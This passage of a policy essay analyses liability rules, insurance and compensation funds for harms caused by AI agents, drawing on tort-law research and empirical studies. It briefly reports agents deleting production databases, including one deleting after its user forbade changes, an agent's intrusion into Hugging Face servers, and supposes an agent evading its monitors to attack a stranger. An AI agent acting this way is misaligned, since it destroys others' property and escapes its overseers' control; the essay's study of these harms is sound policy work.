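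The catastrophic-harm bill would do little for most victims of agents. In the example, million-dollar deletions would pass the property threshold only if more than a thousand happened within a year and courts treated data as property. The bill would not have helped PocketOS, and it would probably have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face only if a court considered the company's servers critical infrastructure. It would give a developer no reason to prevent a $50 million accident. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act appears more useful for ordinary accidents.

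An Illinois bill, SB 3444, takes nearly the opposite approach to similar disasters. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would protect developers that publish safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless could escape liability. Its published reports might help regulators and customers, but in the stranger's case it would have almost the same financial incentive to take care as it has with no liability.

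The best objection to strict liability is that a developer which pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back useful models, as Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Suppose the firm that gains $7,000 from its unattended agent also creates $3,000 of benefits for other people, perhaps by fixing bugs in free software. The total benefit is then $10,000, more than the $9,000 cost. The firm will use the agent under negligence, but under strict liability it still won't, and society loses the $1,000 difference.

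Supporters of strict liability can reply that most industries create some benefits they can't charge for, and that governments can subsidise those benefits without leaving injured strangers uncompensated. This argument is persuasive for a coding agent doing a company's private work, but weaker for a model that helps hospitals and utilities find flaws in their software. If the developer withheld that model, many people could be less safe, and a subsidy might not arrive in time.

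### Negligence, with some repairs

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, prefers negligence because it applies to almost anything a developer might do carelessly. It covers a model that is stolen, given away or used only internally, whereas product liability may require a commercial sale. This breadth helps in a case like OpenAI's test, which involved no sale.

But Ramakrishnan identifies two gaps in existing negligence law. The first is that developers often owe no duty to prevent purely financial or emotional harm. He would extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it. Hugging Face could then claim the cost of its investigation even if a court considered that cost purely financial, because a person who broke into its servers would have committed a crime.

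The second gap is that carelessness is hard to prove. Ramakrishnan would let a claimant's case go to a jury if a model had clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The AI LEAD Act contains a similar idea for product defects. Such a rule would suit a case in which an agent deleted a database after its user had forbidden any changes.

Even with these repairs, a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing, so strangers would still bear the remaining $5,000 in the example and businesses would still use too many risky agents. Ramakrishnan can reply that overuse matters less when agents create large benefits for others. He also doesn't rely on tort law alone, and calls for regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate and reduce their models' risks. If such checks existed, they could cover some of the research that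 a negligence claim can't.

### Leaving the loss to contract

Some writers on AI policy would rely mainly on contracts between developers and their business customers. In one version, AI systems would negotiate terms for each use. A florist would get generous protection at a low price, while a hospital would pay more or accept more of the risk. In exchange, developers would get protection from tort claims. This approach is attractive because the parties know more about a particular job than a court will years later. A developer could offer a lower price to a firm with a tested backup, as in the bargaining example.

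This would suit informed companies well, but it would suit consumers and small firms less well because they seldom read the terms. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, though, as they do for insurance policies.

A contract between a developer and its customer is a good way to divide losses between them, but a poor substitute for liability to strangers, who have signed nothing. The two companies could promise in the contract to compensate strangers, but they have little reason to do so unless they would otherwise face a lawsuit. A law could make that promise a condition of protection from tort claims. This might work, but it would amount to strict liability or compulsory insurance, and the stranger's protection would come from the legal requirement rather than the companies' bargaining.

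### Open models, new entrants and disclosure

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has little control over it after release. The developer can't force users to install an update, and if the model is free, it has no price to raise. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model or anything derived from it during the first five years. Many companies would probably stop releasing the weights of their best models.

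People disagree about whether that would be a loss. Ramakrishnan notes that open release lets outside researchers study how a model works, which usually requires its weights, and that it may reduce the power of a few large companies. Open release also gives hostile governments and criminals a model that nobody can recall. The argument about unpaid benefits is stronger for open models than for closed ones because so many of the benefits go to people other than the developer. Negligence seems the better rule for ordinary losses, since a court could weigh those benefits and still hold a developer liable for releasing a dangerous model without testing it. The argument for strict liability is stronger for a disaster that kills hundreds of people, because the developer could not reverse the release.

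New companies may also find strict liability harder to bear. Suppose a start-up has 100 customers, each using an agent with the confirmation step and creating a 0.5% yearly risk of a $1,000,000 loss to a stranger. Its expected liability is $500,000 a year, but if the accidents are independent, it has about a 9% chance of owing $2,000,000 or more that year. A rival with 100,000 customers would owe far more in total but could predict the amount much more accurately.

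Liability insurance would help the start-up. Shavell explains that insurance need not weaken incentives if insurers can see how careful each company is and set premiums accordingly. An insurer could check whether an agent's confirmation step is on, but would struggle to judge how well a developer had trained its model. A negligence rule isn't necessarily better for new companies, either. Yao warns that unpredictable liability can discourage innovation, and a start-up may not be able to afford a long dispute over what reasonable care required.

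Both negligence and strict liability can make a developer reluctant to look for problems or talk about them. Under negligence, an internal test that reveals a danger can become the claimant's best evidence that the developer knew about it. Strict liability reduces this reluctance because the claimant doesn't have to prove what the developer knew. A developer that will have to pay for accidents anyway also has a reason to find their causes. But logs and incident reports can still show that the developer's agent caused the harm, which gives the developer a reason to keep fewer of them.

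Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society depends on developers to discover their models' risks. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that the secrecy of AI laboratories already makes it hard to establish who is liable, and propose a system of safety documentation. Such a system would work best if the law required companies to keep these records and penalised them for failing to, even when no one had been harmed. A developer could then not improve its position in court by keeping no logs.

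## Does the threat of lawsuits make products safer in practice?

In the economic models, a developer facing an expected liability bill of $20,000 a year spends $4,000 to cut it to $5,000. Researchers have looked for this response among makers of aircraft, cars, vaccines and medical devices, and among companies that hold personal data. The evidence that liability makes products safer is weaker than the evidence that it changes how customers use them and what companies choose to sell.

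### Cars, aircraft and vaccines

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that lawsuits add little safety where customers and regulators already push manufacturers to make products safe. Carmakers, for example, began fitting stability control before the law required it, because buyers wanted it. Polinsky and Shavell therefore count only the safety that liability adds beyond what manufacturers would have provided anyway, and they doubt that this added safety is worth the legal costs for widely sold products such as cars and drugs.

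Their evidence comes mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, when product lawsuits multiplied:

| Product | Change in liability | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | Liability grew between 1950 and 1988 | A statistical analysis found no measurable effect on deaths |
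| A childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from about 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

These comparisons are crude, because regulation and other things changed over the same years. John Graham, the researcher who studied cars, also examined five specific safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. He concluded that publicity and regulators would eventually have forced the improvements in every case, though lawsuits may have brought some of them sooner.

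In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Zipursky and Goldberg replied the same year that Polinsky and Shavell had come "nowhere near" proving their claim and had ignored several benefits of liability. The reply is fair, because failing to detect an effect in national accident figures does not prove there is none, and Polinsky and Shavell themselves call the literature limited.

Their argument is also weaker for agents than for aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft closely, and people who fly planes have a strong reason to study their safety records. No American regulator checks agents in the same way, and a small firm can hardly test one. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger for products that few people buy, which would include most extensions. They consider it stronger still for harm to strangers, who can't punish a company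 by taking their business elsewhere.

Publicity puts some pressure on the companies around popular agents. Railway changed its delete command after Crane's post about PocketOS, although he had not sued the company. It had not changed the command 11 days earlier, when another customer lost a volume. A company that decides what to fix based on damage to its reputation may not act until a loss becomes widely known.

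### What owners did when aircraft makers stopped paying

Liability can make a product's users less safe. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) links the rise in aircraft makers' liability costs to a 90% fall in sales of new small planes. Owners kept flying old ones, and the paper estimates that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some people to buy homebuilt planes, which have worse safety records. The estimate assumes that liability caused the fall in sales, but a recession and expensive fuel probably contributed.

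Agents probably won't age in the same way, because developers can update them remotely. The comparison with homebuilt planes is closer, because if liability made commercial agents much more expensive, some users would switch to a free one such as OpenClaw and might give it access to everything on their computers.

In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the change to study owners and pilots separately from manufacturers. A manufacturer could not redesign a plane it had sold 18 years earlier, so any sudden change in accidents after a plane turned 18 was probably due to the people using it.

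The researchers matched the federal aircraft register to accident records for 1982–2003 and drew a sample of 20,000 planes. They compared planes on either side of the age limit, before and after the law, allowing for each plane's age and model. Once the maker's liability ended, the chance of an accident fell by about 11%. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the published version's figure as 13.6%.

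Two checks support the result. Planes that turned 18 after 1994 showed a similar fall, and a test using 1987 as the year Congress acted found no fall. The narrowest comparison, between planes aged 17 and 19, gave a result in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

Owners retired some planes sooner. Pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and they flew much less at night. Some of the safety gain therefore came from flying less, but the data on flying hours were too coarse to show how much. Flying less prevents accidents, but owners also lose some use of their planes.

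The study is good evidence that liability rules affect how careful customers are. Pilots took more care when they or their families could no longer sue the manufacturer, even though their own lives were already at stake. A firm that risks only its data might respond even more strongly, for example by keeping a separate backup. This supports reducing the damages a careless deployer can recover.

Helland and Tabarrok's study does not support freeing the developer from liability. They chose old planes because the makers could do little more to them, whereas an agent's developer can change its product quickly. Ending the developer's liability might encourage the deployer to keep a backup, but it might also encourage the developer to drop the confirmation step. If the agent damaged a stranger's system, the deployer's backup would not help, so only the loss of the confirmation step would matter.

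### Research spending and the implant makers

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that liability discouraged invention, as critics also fear, only when its costs were very high. The study compared large American manufacturers' liability insurance costs in the 1980s with their research spending. At the average level, liability costs raised research intensity by 15%.

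Companies may have been paying for research into safer designs. But the data covered only one point in time, and a company with new and dangerous products might spend heavily on both research and insurance without one causing the other. The turning point is also hard to apply to agents, because there are too few past claims to show what level of liability would count as very high.

Medical implants are the best-documented case of liability doing harm. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the much larger company that had supplied the polymer. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Other suppliers became afraid to sell to any implant maker, and many stopped.

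Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used patents filed between 1985 and 1995 to measure the damage to innovation. They compared patents for implants such as heart valves, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for medical devices that stay outside the body. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. The drop was larger among American companies than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Polymer patenting didn't fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

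In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered over the following years. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They don't subtract the harm some of those devices might have done, and their analysis of the recovery is only illustrative.

They suggest that the same thing could happen in artificial intelligence, where large suppliers serve many small companies and the risks are hard to predict. The analogy works differently for models and extensions:

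- **Models.** Agents are a large part of a model developer's business, so it is unlikely to abandon them as DuPont's competitors abandoned implants. It might refuse customers in risky fields such as hospitals, or small firms that could not pay their share of a judgment. Those firms could switch to an open-weight model from a developer that victims would find harder to sue.
- **Extensions.** A company such as Postmark earns nothing directly from a free connector, and a volunteer earns nothing at all. Either could withdraw an extension as easily as the polymer suppliers left the implant market, and every agent that relied on it would lose a tool.

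An exemption like the 1998 one therefore suits the author of a sound extension, whom the component-parts rule already partly protects. It suits a model developer less well. The surgeon decides where a polymer goes, but a model's output determines the agent's next command, and the developer can reduce the risk by training the model better.

### Device makers during a lawsuit

The implant study concerns suppliers, while *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2024, published in an economics journal in 2026) looks at companies that made the allegedly defective product. It follows 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and records when each asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear a new device.

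During major litigation, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to market a new device in the affected category. Competitors' applications in that category fell by about half as much. The defendants' applications in other categories did not fall, nor did their patenting, and applications in the affected category recovered soon after the litigation ended.

The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits also seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of reported problems, and the defendants filed more patents related to safety. This is the most direct evidence here that lawsuits improve products, but it is seriously limited because Galasso and Luo don't know how often doctors used each device, so they can't calculate the risk per patient. Doctors may also have kept the newer devices away from their sickest patients.

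The litigation lasted about seven years on average. An agent's developer will have replaced its model many times by then, so a verdict may concern a product that nobody still uses. Any deterrent effect would have to come mostly from the threat of the next lawsuit. The study also warns that lawyers tell device makers to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the victim may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. This matters more for agents, because such caution could delay a safety update that would otherwise reach every customer within hours.

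Galasso and Luo also found that lawsuits depend on what the public can see. For about 20 years, the FDA let makers of some products send certain accident reports to a database that it did not publish. Companies with more of their reports in that database were less likely to be sued. An AI agent's logs can be far more detailed than a doctor's report, but they usually belong to the developer or the deployer. They will strengthen the threat of lawsuits only if victims can obtain them.

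### Breach laws and computer security

Research on data breaches is closer to the subject of AI agents because it concerns software and attackers. Most of it studies laws that make a company tell people when it has lost their data. California passed the first in 2002, and every state had one by 2018. The laws were supposed to improve security by exposing careless companies to lost sales and lawsuits.

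Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 to compare states before and after they passed a disclosure law. They found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. Many victims never complain, however. The laws may have led companies to protect data better, or they may have warned people in time to freeze their credit, which would have helped those people without making any computer safer.

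A later study, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), covers all 50 states and finds no fall in the number or size of breaches and no lasting fall in the misuse of stolen data. Breaches are difficult to count, though, because these laws force companies to reveal incidents they would once have hidden. Romanosky and colleagues point out that this added reporting alone can make breaches seem to increase.

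Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, avoided that problem by checking what companies did. Web servers often report their software version, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, keeps those reports. Using records for 213,810 companies, he found that California's disclosure law led firms based there to run server software that was 1.8–2.8% newer, or perhaps ten days. Companies elsewhere also had to obey the law if they had Californian customers, so the comparison may understate its effect, but the effect would have to be several times larger to matter much.

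The response may be weak partly because customers seldom punish a company for a breach. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, compared 20 weeks of debit card sales at 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a branch of Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with sales at 114 stores farther away. They found no sign that customers had switched. Their sales estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a 10% fall, but their estimate for the number of visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

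Companies respond when a law rewards a particular precaution. Murciano-Goroff cites earlier research showing that organisations encrypted more data in states with a small safe harbour that excused them from reporting the loss of encrypted data.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari compared different versions of the state laws and found that letting victims sue had only a small effect on reports of identity theft, while requiring companies to notify a regulator cut those reports by about 10%. States that chose stricter laws may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a duty to report agents' accidents to a regulator could prevent more harm than a right to sue that few victims use. The right to sue may be worth more to someone whose database an agent has deleted, because they usually know which agent did it, whereas victims of a data breach often can't prove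 which company lost their data.

### Changes that followed lawsuits over AI

AI companies have changed their products after being sued, but the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuits were the reason. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents filed their case. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a year after Megan Garcia sued. By then the Federal Trade Commission was investigating companion chatbots, California had passed a law about them, and newspapers had reported several deaths. Any of these could have been enough to prompt Character.AI's decision without a lawsuit.

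Companies have also made similar changes without a lawsuit from the victim. Replit promised to separate test databases from live ones after Jason Lemkin complained, and OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion. Fear of future claims may have influenced both companies, but embarrassment, worried customers and the engineers' wish to fix the problem may have too.

To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare similar products whose makers faced different legal risks. Agents suit such a study because developers release dated versions and anyone can test their default settings. The researcher could use Murciano-Goroff's method to check whether confirmation steps became more common after a court ruling or a new statute, and whether they spread faster among the developers it covered. Few claims over agents have reached court, so developers' present behaviour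 is weak evidence of how they would respond if victims regularly won.

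## What happens when the liable party cannot pay?

A court can order an extension author to pay $1,000,000, but an author who owns $20,000 can't pay more than that. Most of the loss stays with the victim, and the author has little reason to be careful. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. A rich company can also be judgment-proof if its product could cause a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

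### A $500 check that nobody makes

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the extension leads to a $1,000,000 loss, and a $500 security check would cut that chance to 0.2%. The extension's author is strictly liable and has no insurance.

| Yearly figure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Damages the author expects to pay | $400 | $40 |
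| Author's total cost | $400 | $540 |
| Society's total cost | $20,000 | $2,500 |

The check prevents $18,000 of expected harm but saves the author only $360 in damages, so the author skips it. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people treat a liability larger than their assets as if it were equal to their assets. Here the check pays for itself only if the author owns more than about $27,800.

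A negligence rule does slightly better, because a careful author owes nothing. The check then saves the author the full $400 and is worth making for anyone who owns more than $25,000, though an author with $20,000 still skips it.

The author has no reason to buy insurance either. Even with the check, full cover would cost at least $2,000 a year, and the author expects to lose only $40 without it. Nearly all of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear.

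### A catastrophe larger than the developer

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its agents have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Halving that chance would cost $200 million a year and prevent $500 million a year in expected harm. But because the developer can lose no more than $100 billion, the precaution would save it only $50 million a year in expected damages. Like the author with $20,000, it therefore has a financial reason to skip the precaution.

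Real developers' assets are hard to compare with such a figure. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. That valuation was investors' estimate of the company's worth, and they would lower it if the company's own model had just caused a disaster, so victims would be making claims when the company was least able to pay them.

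Anthropic warned investors in its October filing for a stock market listing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully pay.

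Anthropic warns that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what AI agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in an IPO filing, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a disaster is. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers what shareholders could lose from AI but not what everyone else could lose. Those losses differ most when the company can't pay.

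### Making a solvent party answer

The law can make a richer company liable for the author's extension and let it recover what it can from the author. If the agent's developer had to pay the $1,000,000, it might get $20,000 back and would bear the other $980,000. The $500 check would then save the developer more than $17,000 a year, so it would pay for the check itself or refuse to support the extension without one.

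Shavell points out that this works only if the richer party has assets at stake and can control the other's behaviour. An agent developer can restrict what extensions do, and it is already liable for defects in any extension that counts as part of the agent. A free marketplace is less able to take on liability. Making the $500 check on all 65,175 skills that ClawHub listed in June 2026 would have cost about $33 million, and ClawHub has no sales to pay for it. It would have to drop most of its authors, including many whose work was sound.

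A company can also make itself judgment-proof deliberately, for example by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with almost no money. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent company pay, but they usually require some abuse of the corporate form, and too little capital alone is often not enough. A statute that made parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' agents would prevent this more reliably.

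### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

If the law required the author to carry $1,000,000 of insurance, a fair premium would be $20,000 a year without the check and $2,000 with it. The author would then spend $500 on the check to save $18,000. Compulsory insurance therefore restores the incentive to run the check, which the author lacked because they could not pay the damages, and it also ensures that the victim is paid.

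This depends on the insurer knowing whether the author made the check. If it can't tell, it has to charge every author the same, and an insured author no longer risks even the original $20,000. Shavell (2005) concludes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance can then be worse than requiring people to own a minimum amount of assets. Insurers can reduce the problem by making customers bear part of each loss.

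Even a $2,000 premium would drive out most authors who charge nothing. Shavell also recognises that some activities are worthwhile even when the people doing them can't afford full cover, so the best insurance requirement may be for less than the full harm.

A minimum capital rule has a similar drawback. In the example, requiring authors to own $30,000 would be enough to make the check worthwhile, but the victim would still collect only 3% of the loss. Requiring $1,000,000 would compensate the victim but exclude nearly every individual author. Shavell shows that the ideal requirement is always below the full harm if care affects the chance of an accident. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied care that affects the size of the harm instead, and found that it can be best to exclude judgment-proof people completely. That result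 is more relevant to deployers, whose main precautions are often backups and narrow permissions.

Neither requirement can solve the trillion-dollar problem. No developer could hold that much capital, and no insurer would sell that much cover.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an agent causes a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) to reflect the larger harm that the developer could never pay for. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the goal is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

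In the trillion-dollar example, the developer could not pay $900 billion of the harm. If the chance of that harm is 0.1% a year, the expected unpayable harm is $900 million a year. Suppose the same weakness also leads the developer's agents to break into an average of ten companies a year, at a cost of $5 million each, and every victim sues and wins. The court would divide the $900 million among the ten awards, adding $90 million to each. If only half of the victims won, it would have to add $180 million to each award.

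Taking the precaution now leaves the developer $300 million better off on average. The precaution costs $200 million, but halving the chance of catastrophe reduces the expected punitive damages by $450 million and the developer's expected payment after a catastrophe by another $50 million.

An accident in which an agent evades its monitors and attacks a stranger is much stronger evidence of the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster than one in which an agent deletes the wrong photograph. Weil would therefore weight each award by how closely the risk of the accident is connected to the risk of such a disaster, so that a developer gains most from precautions that reduce both.

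American law puts several obstacles in the way:

- **Fault.** Punitive damages normally require malice, recklessness or something similar. A merely careless developer would usually escape them, and a careful one always would.
- **Proportion.** In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's damages would be constitutional. The award in the example is 18 times. An earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), helps Weil, because the Court upheld $10 million on $19,000 of actual harm, partly in view of the harm the defendant's scheme might have done.
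- **Other victims.** In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's damages are for a risk to millions of such people.
- **State caps.** Virginia, for example, limits punitive damages to $350,000.

A legislature could remove the first and last of these, but not the constitutional limits. It might do better to charge developers a fee for the risk, which would also avoid awarding one victim $90 million for a $5 million loss.

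The practical difficulty is estimating N. A jury that thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.01% would add $9 million to each award, while one that thought it was 1% would add $900 million. Experts' estimates of that chance vary at least as widely. Requiring the parties to use published estimates would make awards more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

Developers might also try to eliminate the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts this objection but says it makes the weighting especially important. The weighting can't help if no small accident occurs, because courts then have no case in which to award damages. In an article for LawAI, a research institute, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with dangers that are unlikely to give warning through small accidents.

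A greater danger may be that developers conceal incidents. Lawsuits already give them a reason to publish less about incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and an extra $90 million per incident would make that reason far stronger.

### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Businesses can't assume that their existing insurance covers agents. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover injury to outsiders and damage to their property. According to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading by November through both these policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

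The new exclusions change little for a third party whose database an agent deletes, because standard general liability policies already define tangible property to exclude electronic data. They matter more if an agent's mistake injures someone, for example by changing a factory machine's settings.

Many insurance policies don't mention AI at all. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report warning that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. Broad AI exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). So much ordinary software now contains AI that an insurer could invoke a broad exclusion even when the AI hardly mattered.

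Cyber insurance seems better suited to these losses, but insurers designed it mainly to cover intrusions. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) notes that insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack before agents raised new questions. PocketOS's agent deleted data using a valid key, with no attacker involved. A policy that pays only for unauthorised access might not have covered that loss, but one that also covers accidental data loss probably would have.

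Specialist cover is beginning to fill the gap. In November 2026 Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized businesses, announced a separate policy for American companies that deploy agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Armilla began arranging AI cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. It assesses a model beforehand and pays if the model later performs worse than expected, so one bad answer from a model that usually does well may not trigger a payment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to an audit against its own standard for agents, which includes repeated testing.

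Insurers usually quote for such cover individually, so there is no going rate. In the invented example, an agent with the confirmation step causes $5,000 of expected loss a year. If an insurer paid out 60% of its premiums in claims and kept the rest for expenses and profit, it would charge about $8,300 to cover that agent and about $33,300 to cover one without the step. The difference is a strong incentive to add the step, which costs $4,000.

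### Can insurers price agents without a claims history?

An insurer would need about 600 claim-free years of experience with similar agents to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a loss was below 0.5%. It could collect that experience in one year by insuring 600 customers. But developers replace their models every few months, and last year's record may be a poor guide to the new model.

Insurers have entered new markets with little data before. They set low coverage limits, write policies for one year at a time and raise prices if claims come in. They can also gather some of the missing evidence by running an agent through thousands of simulated tasks before covering it. This should be good enough for ordinary data deletions, although some early prices will probably be too high and others too low.

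Agents that share a model are harder to insure because one fault can affect many of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 0.5% chance of a $1,000,000 loss. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $50 million and will rarely pay more than $65 million. If a faulty update makes one agent in five delete a database, causing a $1,000,000 loss each time, the insurer owes $2 billion. Insurers can limit the total they will pay for one event, but then some policyholders will have no cover when such an event happens.

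Premiums also reflect only harm that someone can successfully claim for. According to another LawAI commentary, premiums stop tracking risk where safe harbours, federal preemption or weak enforcement prevent claims. If courts refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial loss, an insurer has no reason to charge a developer for the risk of causing it.

### The nuclear cap

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies would not build nuclear reactors without protection from unlimited liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability and arranged money to pay victims. The operator of each large reactor site now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in instalments. Together, the insurance and contributions provide roughly $16 billion.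 Congress has promised only to consider further help if that runs out.

Victims of a serious release of radiation don't have to prove that the operator was careless, because operators must give up the defence that they took proper care. The operator's insurance also covers its suppliers, so victims needn't work out which company's part failed. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far below the scheme's limit. The scheme has never faced an accident on the scale of Fukushima.

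The cap weakens deterrence, since an operator that causes a $100 billion accident contributes no more to the second layer than an operator of the same size that did nothing wrong. Three things partly offset this: a federal regulator licenses and inspects every plant, an accident destroys the operator's own expensive reactor, and operators have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. After Three Mile Island, they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants.

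AI agents have none of that supervision. In the trillion-dollar example, if the developer's liability were capped at $10 billion, the $200 million precaution would be worth $5 million a year to the developer instead of $50 million. Ten developers contributing $2 billion each would raise $20 billion, or 2% of the loss. A shared fund might encourage developers to inspect one another, but they are competitors with secrets to protect, and a company that releases its model's weights may no longer exist when contributions are due.

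FAI's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) argues for limiting liability on the grounds that innovative technologies, such as rocket launches and COVID vaccines, have very often had limited exposure to lawsuits. The pattern is suggestive, but the car industry grew up without such protection, and reactor construction in the United States nearly ceased for decades despite the cap on nuclear liability. A cap makes sense if developers accept strict liability, insurance and inspection in exchange. By itself, it makes the judgment-proof problem worse, because it limits what companies must pay even when they could afford more.

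### The vaccine injury programme

*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes no-fault compensation as a "net" for people harmed by agents, alongside the stick of lawsuits and the carrot of immunity for good conduct. The best-known American example is the programme Congress created in 1986 to compensate people injured by vaccines without a finding of fault, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine surged and manufacturers began leaving the market.

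Vaccine buyers fund the US vaccine injury compensation programme through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A claimant files against the government in a special court. A table lists recognised injuries for each vaccine, and if one appears within the stated time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Anyone with a different injury has to prove the cause, which can take years. The 1986 Act covers medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 each for pain and suffering and for a death. The programme also pays reasonable legal fees, even for many claims that fail. It has paid more than $5 billion.

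In return, manufacturers are largely safe from lawsuits. Claimants must go through the programme before suing, and in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the US Supreme Court held that they can't sue over a vaccine's design. The tax doesn't depend on how safe a manufacturer's product is, so it gives manufacturers no reason to make safer vaccines. But American children still moved to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects in the 1990s, after most of the liability had gone, because regulators and public health officials pushed for it.

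### A fund for people harmed by agents

A similar fund would suit strangers with modest losses, who now have to bring a lawsuit that could cost more than they recover. Its table could list events that can be proved from a log, such as an agent deleting data on a system its deployer had no right to enter. The fund could pay the cost of restoring the data but not lost profits. It should not cover deployers' own losses, so that they still have a reason to keep backups and a dishonest firm can't delete its own data and blame the agent.

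The levy should depend on risk. If every developer paid a flat $10,000 for each agent, adding the confirmation step wouldn't lower anyone's levy. If the fund charged $5,000 with the step and $20,000 without it, a developer who spent $4,000 on the step would save $15,000 on the levy. Like an insurer, the fund would struggle to judge precautions it can't see, so it should also be able to recover its payments from anyone who was careless and can pay.

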